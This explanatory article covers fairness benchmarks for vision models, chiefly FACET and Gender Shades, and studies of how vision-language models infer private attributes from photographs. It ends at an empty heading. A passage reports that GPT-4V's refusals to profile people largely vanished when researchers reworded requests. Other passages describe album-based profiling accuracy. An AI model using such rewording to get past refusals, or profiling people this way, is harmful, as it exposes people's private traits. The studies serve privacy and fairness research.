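# Fairness benchmarks for visual models that avoid inferring people's sensitive attributes

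## What does a fairness benchmark for visual models measure?

A fairness benchmark for visual models is a fixed set of images, labels and tasks that researchers use to compare how a model behaves across groups of people. The models range from narrow tools, such as software that finds faces for a camera's autofocus, to vision-language models, which take images and text and either answer in text or match images with text. A researcher runs the model on every image, scores the outputs and compares the scores between groups.

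The sorting requires a label for each person pictured, such as an age group, gender or skin tone. Someone has to supply these labels, and many of them record sensitive attributes, which are traits whose disclosure or use can harm a person.

### Five tasks and one picture

Given a photograph of a nurse in blue scrubs standing beside a patient's bed, researchers can test a model in at least five ways.

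In classification, the model picks a label from a fixed list, such as "nurse", "doctor" and "hairdresser". The answer counts as correct if it matches the label human annotators chose.

In detection, the model draws a box around each person or object of a given kind. The tester compares each box with one that an annotator drew, dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. The model's box counts as a hit if the result passes a threshold, commonly 0.5 or 0.75. The same box around a nurse may therefore count as a hit at 0.5 but a miss at 0.75.

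In visual grounding, a model must locate the person or object that a phrase describes. Given "the nurse" and an image of a nurse and a patient, it should draw a box around the nurse. A box around the patient is an error even if it fits the patient well, because the model has to connect the phrase to the right person as well as detect people.

In captioning, the model writes a description, such as "A nurse checks on a patient." Because it doesn't choose from a list, it can mention a stethoscope that is not in the picture or call a male nurse a doctor.

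Visual question answering covers any question about an image. A photograph of a room shows how many people are in it, but not whether the person standing is good at their job. On the second question, a model should abstain by answering that the image does not give enough evidence.

Testers can check a model's output against labeled boxes and classes, though the correct label is sometimes ambiguous. Scrubs, for example, don't show whether someone is a nurse or a doctor. Captions and free-form answers often have no single correct version, so researchers compare what the model writes about different groups.

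### Disparity and intersectional groups

A disparity is the difference in a model's score or output between two groups. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023), in *FACET*, a benchmark of 32,000 images with labels from trained annotators, define it through recall, the share of true cases that the model gets right:

disparity = recall for group 1 − recall for group 2

Zero means equal recall, and a positive number means higher recall on group 1. As an invented example, suppose a model classifies 1,000 photographs, each showing one nurse.

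| Age and skin tone | Photographs | Model answers "nurse" | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Younger, lighter | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| Younger, darker | 250 | 230 | 92% |
| Older, lighter | 250 | 230 | 92% |
| Older, darker | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

An overall recall of 90% can hide large differences between groups. Splitting the photographs by age alone gives a recall of about 94% for younger nurses and 83% for older ones, a disparity of 11 points, and splitting them by skin tone alone gives the same result. Splitting them by both attributes shows that the model misses four in ten older, darker-skinned nurses, which puts their recall 35 points below that of the best group. People who share two or more attributes, as these nurses do, form an intersectional group. Their low recall has little effect on the average because they appear in only a tenth of the photographs. If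 the model missed all of them, overall recall would still be 84%.

Crossing attributes quickly makes the groups small. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, a benchmark whose subjects consented and described themselves. Crossing age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone divides it into 1,234 groups with a median size of nine images. In a group of nine, one mistake changes the score by 11 percentage points.

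Small gaps therefore need an estimate of chance error, and Nemavhola, Viriri and Chibaya (2026), in *Reassessing demographic bias in face attribute classification*, criticize many studies for omitting one. Their experiment shows how much a disparity depends on the test images. They used three image models to guess the race of each face by copying the label of the most similar face in the same dataset. With the same models and method, the gap between the best and worst racial groups was 11 to 13 points on FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by race, and 47 to 49 points on the less balanced UTKFace. A disparity measured on one set of images may therefore not carry over to another.

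When a task has no correct answer, a fairness benchmark compares distributions of outputs. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) collects a model's outputs for each group and checks whether they differ. A model shows a disparity if the stories it writes for men feature mechanics more often than the stories it writes for women, even though no single story is wrong.

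A model can have a disparity of zero and still perform badly, for example by missing every nurse or calling every stranger a threat. It therefore helps to measure validity separately. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) does this by checking whether a response follows the evidence or abstains when there is none.

### Gender Shades

The best-known example of an average hiding a gap is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and Face++ sold to developers. Each classifier labeled a photograph of a face "female" or "male".

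Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, of which the first three counted as lighter and the last three as darker.

The three classifiers' overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. The error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8% with Microsoft's classifier, 34.5% with Face++ and 34.7% with IBM's. For lighter-skinned men, it never exceeded 0.8%. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the benchmark but accounted for well over half of each classifier's errors.

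Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether differences in photography explained the pattern, since the European portraits were sharper and more uniform than some of the African ones. The pattern held in the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker subjects. All of Microsoft's errors in that subset were on darker-skinned women.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, found that all three companies had responded with new versions within seven months, and that the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still had much higher error rates for people other than white men, according to a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*. This fits the idea that being named publicly prompted the three companies to improve their systems,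 although two companies are a small comparison group.

This success is awkward because the audited products were built to guess people's gender, and fixing the disparity meant guessing it more accurately. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* reports that, among the vendors, IBM later stopped producing face analysis software and Microsoft announced that it would retire its gender classification.

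### Identification and attribute inference

Public debate tends to use "facial recognition" for two different tasks, identification and attribute inference. Identification means working out which individual a picture shows. Attribute inference means guessing a person's traits from a picture, whether or not anyone identifies them.

The law review article *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"* (Xiang, 2022) distinguishes three face technologies. Face verification compares one face with one reference, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Face identification compares one face with many, as when police search a collection of driver's licence photographs for a suspect. Face analysis attaches labels such as "male" or "smiling" and needs no reference photograph of the person.

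Identification would match the nurse's face in the hospital photograph against a staff directory and return a name. Attribute inference would return "woman, about fifty, probably an immigrant" and no name. Either can happen without the other, and they do harm in different ways. A false match can put the wrong person in jail. Xiang describes the case of Nijeer Parks, a Black man who spent ten days in jail after police arrested him in 2019 following a faulty match. A wrong inference can misgender someone, and a correct one about religion or sexual orientation may be worse because it can expose what the person chose to keep private. Removing names from a dataset gives some protection against identification but almost none against inference, because the faces remain visible.

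### Three points at which inference enters

A fairness benchmark can lead to inferences about people's sensitive attributes when people label the test images, when a tester asks the model a question, and when others reuse the released data.

Fairness benchmarks label the people in their images before any model runs. FairFace got its labels from crowdworkers who guessed each person's race, gender and age. By Xiang's account, a guess became the official label if two workers agreed on it, and the image was discarded if none agreed. Xiang objects that this procedure may exclude people who do not fit the categories neatly, such as multiracial or transgender people. Gender Shades also relied on judgment, taking its gender labels from names, titles and the person's appearance in the portrait. FACET's annotators recorded perceived labels, which describe how a person appears to the annotator and not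 necessarily how the person identifies. FHIBE uses labels reported by the people pictured. Xiang and colleagues prefer self-reported labels because guesses about race and gender can entrench stereotypes, distress people who are mislabelled, and undermine any analysis based on them.

A benchmark's questions can require the model to infer people's attributes. Hirota and colleagues observe that bias benchmarks for vision-language models typically pair labelled photographs with attribute-inferring prompts, which ask the model to judge a trait, role or status of the person pictured, as in "Is this person a CEO or a secretary?" Many models comply. Khazaie and colleagues found that the weakest model in their test inferred things like qualifications, threat or illness on 99% of the questions that could not be answered from its input. Other tasks require much less inference. A detector can box every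 person in the hospital room without inferring anything about who they are. Captioning is in between, because "Describe the image" doesn't ask for a trait but the model may still mention one.

Reuse is the hardest of these to control, since it happens after the dataset is released. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) traced the reuse of three well-known face and person datasets. They found 41 derivatives, meaning altered datasets or models trained on the originals. Seven of these added new annotations. Four labelled gender, three labelled race or ethnicity, and two labelled other attributes such as "attractiveness".

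FairFace was also created to measure and reduce bias, yet researchers now use a classifier of the same name to infer people's demographics. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) reports that FairFace classifies gender with 97% accuracy on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) takes all its race and gender figures from the tool, after measuring about 96% accuracy on race and over 99% on gender. The faces in the second study are computer-generated, so nobody's privacy is at stake. Both studies pursue fairness, but someone with other aims could use the tool in the same way.

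Most of these benchmarks still carry group labels, so "avoiding inference" can mean asking people about themselves instead of guessing, dropping questions that call for a guess, or restricting what later users may do. A benchmark can do one of these without doing another. The method of Hirota and colleagues never asks the model about the person pictured, but it sorts the photographs by FairFace's gender and race labels, which began as crowdworkers' guesses. FHIBE removes the guesswork from labelling, but its dataset links the faces of 1,981 people to their age, pronouns and ancestry.

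### Why not simply leave the labels out?

Without labels, nobody could have computed the 60% in the invented table. The model would have been released with its score of 90%, and older, darker-skinned nurses would have borne the errors. *Awareness in Practice* (2019), a study of employment, credit and health care in the United States, argues more generally that organisations cannot address disparities they cannot see. It also found the law inconsistent, requiring some companies to collect sensitive attributes and forbidding others to do so. The 38 practitioners interviewed for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) often lacked the demographic data they felt they needed, but the study does not recommend that companies simply collect more.

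One way to handle missing labels is to estimate them. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system, already in large-scale use, that estimates people's race or ethnicity as probabilities and adds privacy protections. This makes it possible to measure fairness and limits what information leaks, but creating the labels still requires inferring a sensitive attribute.

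Labelling people's sensitive attributes can make a dataset hazardous. IBM's Diversity in Faces, which Xiang discusses at length, was meant to make face analysis fairer by providing more varied photographs. IBM had no race labels, so it used measurements of skin colour and skull shape as substitutes, an approach uncomfortably similar to physiognomy. The photographs came from Flickr under licences that covered copyright, but the people in them had not agreed to their use in training facial recognition. Lawsuits followed, including some against other companies that had used the data.

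Xiang argues that being "unseen" in datasets does not necessarily protect people from being "mis-seen" when a model is used on them. In policing, for example, poor accuracy on people of colour did not stop police from using the technology on them. The argument is strong for systems that will be used regardless, but weaker where a ban is possible. Xiang accepts that in law enforcement a ban would resolve the tension between keeping people out of datasets and recognising them accurately.

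Xiang and colleagues list the options for a developer who wants to check a model today: public datasets with legal or ethical risks, consent-based datasets of limited use, proprietary data that outsiders cannot inspect, retracted datasets that still circulate, or no check at all. FHIBE is their attempt to add a better option. A benchmark can also acquire legal risks after its release. Gender Shades used public photographs of public figures, a relatively uncontroversial source, but European data protection law now covers many of those portraits, and the Algorithmic Justice League no longer distributes the dataset. It has released the classifiers' original outputs instead. Researchers can reanalyse what the three products returned in 2017, but they cannot test a new model on the same faces with those outputs alone.

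## What can models infer about people from photographs?

A photograph can reveal facts about the person who posted it even if nobody appears in it. A football team's logo on a dormitory wall suggests where the student lives, and a tax form in a kitchen may show which state the person lives in. People can spot such clues, but going through pictures one at a time is slow. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of whether vision-language models can make the same inferences.

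### Photographs with nobody in them

The researchers collected pictures from Reddit, where people post under pseudonyms, and favoured ones that did not show people. Because the material was sensitive, they did the labelling themselves. For each picture, they wrote down whatever they could reliably work out about the poster, using only the picture and as much time and web searching as they needed. They then read the poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label that conflicted with them. This left 554 labels for eight attributes. They deliberately left out race and mental health.

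Of the seven models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4V did best. The table compares its accuracy with that of CogAgent-VQA, the best open-source model, and Google's Gemini-Pro.

| Attribute | GPT-4V | CogAgent-VQA | Gemini-Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sex | 94.5% | 80.5% | 52.3% |
| Place of residence | 87.0% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Place of the picture | 79.3% | 63.0% | 87.0% |
| Education | 77.8% | 52.8% | 63.9% |
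| Occupation | 77.4% | 71.0% | 51.6% |
| Age | 74.4% | 67.1% | 56.1% |
| Marital status | 69.2% | 61.5% | 26.9% |
| Income | 46.3% | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| All labels | 77.6% | 66.4% | 60.8% |

Only about a tenth of the labels came from pictures that showed any part of a person, such as a hand or a reflection. GPT-4V got 88.9% of those labels right and 76.4% of the rest, so it did not depend on seeing people. An answer about a place counted as correct if it named the right country, but GPT-4V matched the full detail of the label, often a city or state, for only 58% of the residences.

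These figures do not measure how likely an ordinary photograph is to reveal facts about its owner, because the test includes only facts that a careful person had already worked out. The scoring also penalised caution. Gemini-Pro did badly on sex mainly because it often answered that sex could not be inferred from a picture without a person in it. Guessing someone's sex from a room presumably relies on assumptions about what men and women own, so a fairness benchmark could reasonably count Gemini-Pro's answer as correct.

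The models ranked in nearly the same order at inferring personal attributes as they did on MMMU, a general test of visual understanding and reasoning. Tömekçe and colleagues conclude that the risk will grow as models improve, and that developers may find it hard to remove this ability without making the models less useful. Seven models are a small sample, but the cost figures also suggest a growing risk. Labelling the set took the researchers about 40 hours, worth $1,400, while GPT-4V processed it in five minutes for $12. GPT-4V's refusals offered little protection, since they almost disappeared when the researchers reworded their requests.

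### Several photographs of one person

An album holds more clues about a person than a single picture. In *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 251 volunteers from 31 occupations to provide ten photographs each and report twelve personal attributes, including age, health, income and personality type. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 62% accuracy with five photographs per person and reached 80% with ten, while an eleventh added almost nothing. A system in which several models compared the pictures and pooled their findings reached 90.5%. Fifty human participants, who could use search engines, averaged 75.5% and took more than three times as long.

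The 90.5% probably overstates what a model could infer from a stranger's album. The volunteers chose photographs that hinted at their attributes, and some replaced their own with similar public ones. Many of the scores give credit for near misses, and Claude graded the models' answers, including its own, on age, region, occupation and personality. Results for income show how much such choices matter. Liu and colleagues' system scored 93.6 on income, while GPT-4V got under half right on the Reddit pictures. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), which uses synthetic users, every model scored below 6 on income even when given both text and images. Adding images to the text did raise the average score for sex from 19 to 93.

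Liu and colleagues found that Claude and ChatGPT-4o tended to place people in higher socioeconomic categories than they belonged to. A model that infers attributes can therefore invade some people's privacy and misdescribe others in a consistent direction.

Profiling becomes more dangerous when a model can tie the clues to one individual. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 40 invented people, each represented by a set of images and a written profile, with a name, a face and private details such as an address. Models had to decide, for example, whether two images concerned the same person, or trace a face to a location and then to an identity. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking scored 0.87 out of 1 on these linking tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.46. Most of that gap came from refusals, which counted as failures. When GPT-5 answered, it was right 91% of the time.

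A version of Qwen3-VL one eighth the size scored the same 0.87. Inference may improve with general capability, as Tömekçe and colleagues found, but it doesn't require a large model. A model that small can run on a personal computer, where its developer can't monitor how people use it. However, the invented profiles are more consistent than real life, because Sun and colleagues built stable links between the clues and each identity.

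### How severe is a disclosure?

Accuracy figures treat a correct guess about someone's age like a correct guess about an illness. Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, propose a scale that separates them. It sorts the attributes visible in an image into four levels:

- Level 1 identifies a person by itself, like a recognisable face or a passport number.
- Level 2 is sensitive or points to a person once someone links it to other data, like a full name, a diagnosis or a sexual orientation.
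- Level 3 is harmless alone but helps to identify or profile someone in combination, like age, gender, occupation or a location clue.
- Level 4 is usually benign, like the inside of a home.

With *c*₁ to *c*₄ as the number of attributes present at each level, the raw score is

330*c*₁ + 30*c*₂ + 5*c*₃ + *c*₄

A second step converts this to a number between 0 and 1, with a separate band for each level. In a photograph of a nurse whose face is hidden, the uniform, an apparent age and a location clue would add up to 15. A patient's visible diagnosis would add 30, and a recognisable face would add 330.

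Tsaprazlis and colleagues chose the weights so that one attribute from a higher level always outweighs any combination from lower levels. This fits poorly with their own motivating example, a finding that postal code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. Their scale places all such clues at level 3, so an image with enough of them to identify someone would still score below an image that reveals only a diagnosis.

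The researchers applied the scale to 6,736 images and asked eight models to rate the severity of each. Without guidance, every model's ratings were lower on average than the scale's scores. The models tended to rate images as either private or safe, with little in between. When told to ignore all faces, Google's Gemini 3 Flash often rated medical scenes as nearly harmless. With the four levels spelled out, the share of its ratings that matched the scale rose from 40% to 70%. The scale's own scores are based on labels from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash itself, not on records of actual harm. Even so, a model that rates hospital scenes as low risk is unreliable for deciding which benchmark images are safe to publish.

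### Traits a face does not reveal

In most of the tests above, the pictures contain some evidence. Scrubs are evidence of someone's job, though an actor may wear them too, and a street sign is evidence of where a photo was taken. A face shows roughly how old someone looks, but not whether they are gay or have a criminal record.

A correct inference from evidence in a photograph invades the person's privacy. Even a baseless inference can stigmatise them, because an employer, a neighbour or a police officer may act on it whether or not it is true.

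*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) traces physiognomy, the belief that faces show character, from the nineteenth-century criminologist Cesare Lombroso through Nazi racial classification to recent machine learning. One paper that claimed to detect criminal tendencies from faces has been retracted. Wang and Kosinski reported in 2018 that neural networks could detect sexual orientation from photographs better than people could. Critics replied that such results often reflect how people present themselves in a particular culture rather than their biology.

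Even a real statistical pattern would be a poor basis for judging individuals. Suppose 5% of people have a trait, and a classifier is right about 80% of those with it and 80% of those without it. Among 1,000 people, it would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 190.

Datta and colleagues tested whether image-generating models have learned such ideas. They used 1,002 computer-generated faces to avoid altering pictures of real people. They asked one model from OpenAI and one from Google to change each face, naming a race (Hispanic, Asian, Black or White) and an orientation (gay or straight) in each request, for eight requests per face. The instructions ruled out extra people, flags and symbols because the models had added partners and rainbow pins in a pilot.

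Google's model refused almost none of the drawing requests, while OpenAI's refused between 17% and 30%, depending on which collection the face came from. OpenAI's model sometimes refused a request on one try and complied on the next. It refused more often when the request said "gay" than "straight", and more often for Asian and Hispanic faces than for Black or White ones. Both models consistently declined to say whether a person in a photograph was gay or straight, but their safeguards did not stop them from fulfilling most of the drawing requests.

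The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the "gay" images from the "straight" ones. The classifiers were right 83% to 88% of the time, compared with about half the time, as expected by chance, when both sets came from the same request. Cropping the images to the face made little difference, and accuracy was still 72% among images with neutral expressions.

This is evidence about the models, not about gay people, since both sets of images came from the same original faces. By itself it is weak evidence of stereotyping, because almost any visible change made in response to the request would let a classifier separate the images. A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the stereotype passed from the request into the images, and then into text about the people shown. The researchers showed the models the altered faces without saying how they had been altered, and asked for a short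 character sketch of each person. In 28,472 sketches, jobs in fashion and theatre were more common for the "gay" faces, and sports such as soccer were more common for the "straight" ones. Nursing came up more often for "straight" faces that looked female.

Requests to make someone look like a person with a criminal record gave a similar result. In the first version of the test, classifiers separated "criminal" from "innocent" faces about 97% of the time, but only because the images included mugshot backgrounds and police placards. After the researchers changed the request to exclude these, Google's and OpenAI's models still complied more than 97% of the time. Classifiers then separated the images 71% to 77% of the time for Google's model and 86% to 87% for OpenAI's, with a margin of about ten points. Not every model draws a distinct "criminal" face, since classifiers separated images from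 the open-weight model Qwen only 54% and 61% of the time.

### Who could misuse this, and how a test set could help

Liu and colleagues expect profiles to appeal to data brokers, fraudsters and people planning targeted phishing. The photographs could come from social media, leaked cloud storage or phone apps with access to albums. Governments might also use such profiles. Datta and colleagues note that 66 countries criminalise same-sex sexual activity and that six UN member states punish it with death. In such a country, a tool that claims to detect gay people can get someone arrested even if it doesn't work, as long as officials believe it.

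If a fairness benchmark pairs faces with sensitive labels, such users could train a classifier on the pairs or use the labels to check how well a profiling tool works. They could also match a stranger's photograph to a face in the benchmark and look up the label. A model may even memorize the pairs itself. *DP^2-VL* (2026) describes a dataset built to test whether a model trained on someone's photographs and private associations can later retrieve those associations from new pictures of the person.

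A label for perceived skin tone adds little to what a viewer can already see in the photograph, but publishing a person's self-reported religion or sexual orientation discloses something nobody could reliably infer from their face. Because self-reported labels are more accurate, they are better for measuring fairness but also more useful to someone who wants to harm the people pictured.

Tömekçe and colleagues did not release their labelled Reddit pictures, and Datta and colleagues plan to vet anyone who requests their altered faces. Sun and colleagues could publish their benchmark because the people profiled in it do not exist. People can also protect their own photographs by altering them before posting. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) presents a method that makes barely visible changes, and reports that it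 cut models' average performance on the Reddit test by 45%. The method cannot protect copies that are already online.

### What developers forbid

Developers restrict inference about people by training models to refuse and by setting rules for customers. In its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI reported that the model could be steered to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people in photographs. The company had also added refusals for most questions about sensitive traits.

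OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit building facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them and identifying people remotely in public spaces in real time. They also forbid classifying individuals by traits or biometric data, and name "inferring sensitive attributes" as an example. Customers may not use personal traits or profiling alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

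Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans tracking people through facial recognition without their consent, and unmasking pseudonymous people to harass, surveil or harm them. It also bans systems that use biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. That list doesn't include age and gender, the attributes that fairness benchmarks label most often.

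Such rules can also restrict fairness research. Asking a model to guess the race of people in portraits, in order to compare its errors, looks much like the classification that OpenAI prohibits. OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners case by case. Anthropic's surveillance rules allow aggregated or anonymised analysis, provided it doesn't serve a prohibited purpose.

Neither policy applies to people who download another company's model and run it themselves. Qwen, which anyone can download and run, complied with every request Datta and colleagues made to alter a face.

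## How was FACET built, and what did it find?

Meta published FACET in 2023 to test how image models handle people in ordinary photographs. Gender Shades and FairFace contain only faces, so they can't show whether a detector finds a farmer in a field or whether a model can tell a nurse from a patient. Gustafson and colleagues wanted one set of images for classification, detection, visual grounding and segmentation (tracing a person's outline pixel by pixel).

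FACET contains 31,702 images and 49,551 labelled people. Each person has a bounding box, one or two class labels from a set of 52, such as "nurse" or "backpacker", and labels for 13 attributes, such as age group and hair type.

### Choosing the classes and photographs

The classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. For example, "nurse" sits a few levels below "person". The researchers took the concepts under "person" and removed those that earlier studies had flagged as offensive, which left 1,239.

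To narrow the 1,239 concepts to 52 classes, the researchers kept only those with at least 500 examples in ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled images, so models trained on that collection can be tested without changes. They also limited how deep in the hierarchy a class could sit, to keep the classes about equally specific, since some concepts, such as surgeon, fall under others, such as doctor. Most of the remaining classes are jobs, sports, arts and pastimes.

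The researchers considered choosing concepts by how easily people can picture them, but this worked badly. "Black woman" had the highest possible score, although it names a demographic group. "Mother" is easy to imagine but hard to confirm from a photograph, since a woman with a child may be an aunt or a teacher. Jobs can be ambiguous too, so annotators could give a second class, and classifiers got credit for choosing either one.

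The photographs are part of SA-1B, a much larger Meta collection. They were licensed from a large photo company, according to Meta AI's *FACET Dataset* (2023). Gustafson and colleagues started with about six million images and compared the words in each caption with a list of words for each class. A caption about someone playing the flute, for example, made its image a candidate for "flutist". They didn't use an image model at this step, because a model that overlooks some people would have excluded those people from the test. But captions can also introduce bias. If photographers write "nurse" more readily for women than for men, male nurses are less likely to become candidates.

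Some classes remained much larger than others. FACET has 4,609 people labelled "lawman" and 216 labelled "teacher".

### Five annotation stages

The annotators then worked through five stages:

1. They checked whether each image showed anyone from the candidate classes. This removed about 80% of the images. The researchers also dropped images with more than five matching people, because labelling them would have taken too long.
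2. They drew a box around each matching person and chose a class.
3. Three annotators judged each person's skin tone and checked the box. If any of them found the box too loose, the image went back to the second stage.
4. They labelled the remaining attributes, including gender presentation, age group, hair, headscarves, tattoos, lighting and how much of the person was visible.
5. They marked about 69,000 of the outlines that came with SA-1B as showing a person, hair or clothing.

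Only skin tone received three independent judgments. FACET therefore can't show how often annotators would have disagreed about someone's age or gender presentation.

Before starting, annotators had to pass a test by reproducing labels that the researchers had given to a sample of images. Their most common mistake was to draw the box around a guitar or other object as well as the person holding it. Gustafson and colleagues name six countries in their description of the annotators, but their chart shows 165 people from seven: 51 in the United States, 40 in the Philippines, 21 in Colombia, 20 in Kenya, 15 in Spain, 14 in Egypt and four in Taiwan. The researchers had aimed for similar numbers from each region, but pass rates differed widely.

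This kind of test makes sense for bounding boxes, which are either tight or not. For perceived attributes, it also selects annotators who judge appearance as the researchers do. Someone with a different idea of what looks feminine or old could have failed, so recruiting annotators from a range of countries protects less against shared assumptions than it appears to.

### What the labels record

Annotators labeled gender presentation by whether they saw a person as having more stereotypically male attributes, more stereotypically female attributes, or attributes outside the gender binary. Gustafson and colleagues chose this wording because a photograph cannot establish someone's gender. Annotators also judged age by appearance, as "younger" (under 25), "middle" (25 to 65) or "older" (over 65).

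FACET labels skin tone on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest) and was made with image models in mind. Gender Shades used the Fitzpatrick scale, whose six types describe how easily skin burns in the sun. Gustafson and colleagues rejected the Fitzpatrick scale because it distinguishes poorly among darker tones and has proved unreliable for labelling images.

Lighting changes how skin looks, and annotators' own skin tone can affect how they see other people's. Each of the three annotators therefore chose at least two neighbouring tones, and FACET publishes the number of votes for each tone. If two annotators chose tones 5 and 6 and the third chose 6 and 7, tone 5 would have two votes, tone 6 three and tone 7 one. A person can count towards several tones in the results, so the groups for neighbouring tones contain many of the same people.

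Annotators could mark any attribute "cannot be determined". For skin tone, the instructions let them choose this together with their best guess.

| Perceived label | People (approx.) | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| More stereotypically male | 33,000 | 67% |
| More stereotypically female | 10,000 | 21% |
| Outside the gender binary | 95 | 0.2% |
| Gender presentation unknown | 6,000 | 11% |
| Younger | 9,000 | 18% |
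| Middle | 27,000 | 55% |
| Older | 3,000 | 5% |
| Age unknown | 10,000 | 21% |
| Monk tone 1 (lightest) | 5,000 | 10% |
| Monk tone 4 (most common) | 27,000 | 54% |
| Monk tone 10 (darkest) | 1,000 | 3% |
| Skin tone unknown | 18,000 | 37% |

FACET has no race label. Gustafson and colleagues give three reasons: a viewer cannot reliably see race, labelling it can worsen bias, and wrong labels cause distress. They also warn against treating skin tone as a substitute for race. Without a race label, FACET's annotators have less to guess than FairFace's, but FACET cannot measure disparities between racial groups.

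Annotators assigned 95 people to FACET's non-binary group based on appearance. Many non-binary people don't look non-binary to strangers, and some people who look non-binary aren't, so a score for this group measures how a model performs on people whose gender looks ambiguous. On a strict test of person detection, a model found 76.8% of the non-binary group, compared with 83.1% of the male group and 80.7% of the female group. The figure for the non-binary group is imprecise because, with 95 people, chance alone could move it by eight or nine points.

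Combining attributes produces more groups of this kind. Xiang and colleagues counted 82 groups in FACET based on combinations of gender presentation, age and skin tone. The median group had 284 images, which is large for a fairness benchmark, but the smallest had only one.

### Are the faces blurred?

The faces in FACET's images are probably blurred, because the images are a subset of SA-1B and Meta blurred the faces in its public release of that collection. However, Gustafson and colleagues do not discuss blurring, and Meta AI calls the images "privacy protecting" without explaining how. It is also unclear whether the annotators worked from blurred copies.

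An annotator who cannot see a face has to judge gender presentation from hair, clothes and build, so the label depends more on stereotypes. Age also becomes harder to judge. The annotators recorded facial hair for about 6,000 people and eyewear for about 5,000, so any blurring did not hide everything. Blurring may have contributed to the 37% of people with unknown skin tone, but so may hats, gloves, distance and poor light. The annotators marked 22% of the people as dimly lit and 15% as only minimally visible.

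Blurring faces also gives limited protection. Xiang and colleagues point out that tattoos and birthmarks can still identify a person whose face is hidden. FACET labels 705 people as having tattoos, which makes those people easy to look up.

### Recall and overlap

Gustafson and colleagues calculate the difference in recall between groups separately for each model and class. For example, CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, recognised 57.5% of younger sellers and 86.2% of older ones, a disparity of 57.5 − 86.2 = −28.7 points. The minus sign means that CLIP did worse on the younger group.

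The paper mistakenly says that a value above 1 favours the first group and a value below 1 favours the second. That rule would be right for a ratio, but this measure is a difference, so the dividing line is zero. Under the rule as written, a lead of half a point for the first group would count as a lead for the second.

The researchers chose recall because it is measured only on real people, each of whom has group labels. A false detection, such as a box drawn around a coat stand, can't be assigned to a group. The drawback is that recall ignores false alarms. A model that called every woman a nurse would have perfect recall on female nurses. CLIP showed a similar but much weaker pattern with retailers. Its recall was 17 points higher for the female group, but it also more often gave the label "retailer" to women who were not retailers.

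For detection and grounding, recall also depends on the overlap threshold. The usual name for this measure of overlap is intersection over union. Suppose the annotator's box around a nurse is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the model's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right:

- shared area: 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels
- total area: 120 × 200 = 24,000 pixels
- overlap: 16,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 0.67

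The model counts as having found the nurse at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75. Average recall at a threshold is the share of people the model finds at that threshold. Mean average recall averages this share over ten thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The box in the example passes four of the ten. Low recall at 0.5 usually means the model missed people altogether, while a gap that appears only at 0.75 means it found them but placed the boxes less precisely.

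### Recognising jobs and pastimes

For classification, the researchers used the 21,000 images with a single labelled person, and compared two groups only if each had at least 50 examples of the class. These were the classes with the widest gender gaps for CLIP:

| Higher recall for the male group | Gap (points) | Higher recall for the female group | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Gardener | 16.4 | Dancer | 21.7 |
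| Craftsman | 13.6 | Retailer | 17.0 |
| Labourer | 10.3 | Reporter | 16.0 |
| Skateboarder | 8.8 | Nurse | 12.9 |
| Person praying | 8.8 | Student | 12.8 |

Some of these gaps, such as those for nurses and labourers, follow familiar stereotypes, but the figures don't show what caused the gaps. The annotators' instructions gave both a ballerina and a break-dancer as examples of dancers. If more of the men were break-dancing and CLIP recognised break-dancers less reliably, part of the gap for dancers would come from the style of dance.

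The gaps favor different groups in different classes, so their average across all classes could be near zero even when the gaps in individual classes are large. Gustafson and colleagues therefore report each class separately.

The gaps also vary between models tested on the same photographs, so a developer cannot assume that a disparity in one model will appear in another. CLIP recognised 56.5% of younger painters and 53.9% of older ones. A model trained on ImageNet-21k recognised 37.0% of younger painters and 57.8% of older ones, its widest age gap in any class. Both models did better on older labourers than on younger ones.

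### Skin tone and hair in person detection

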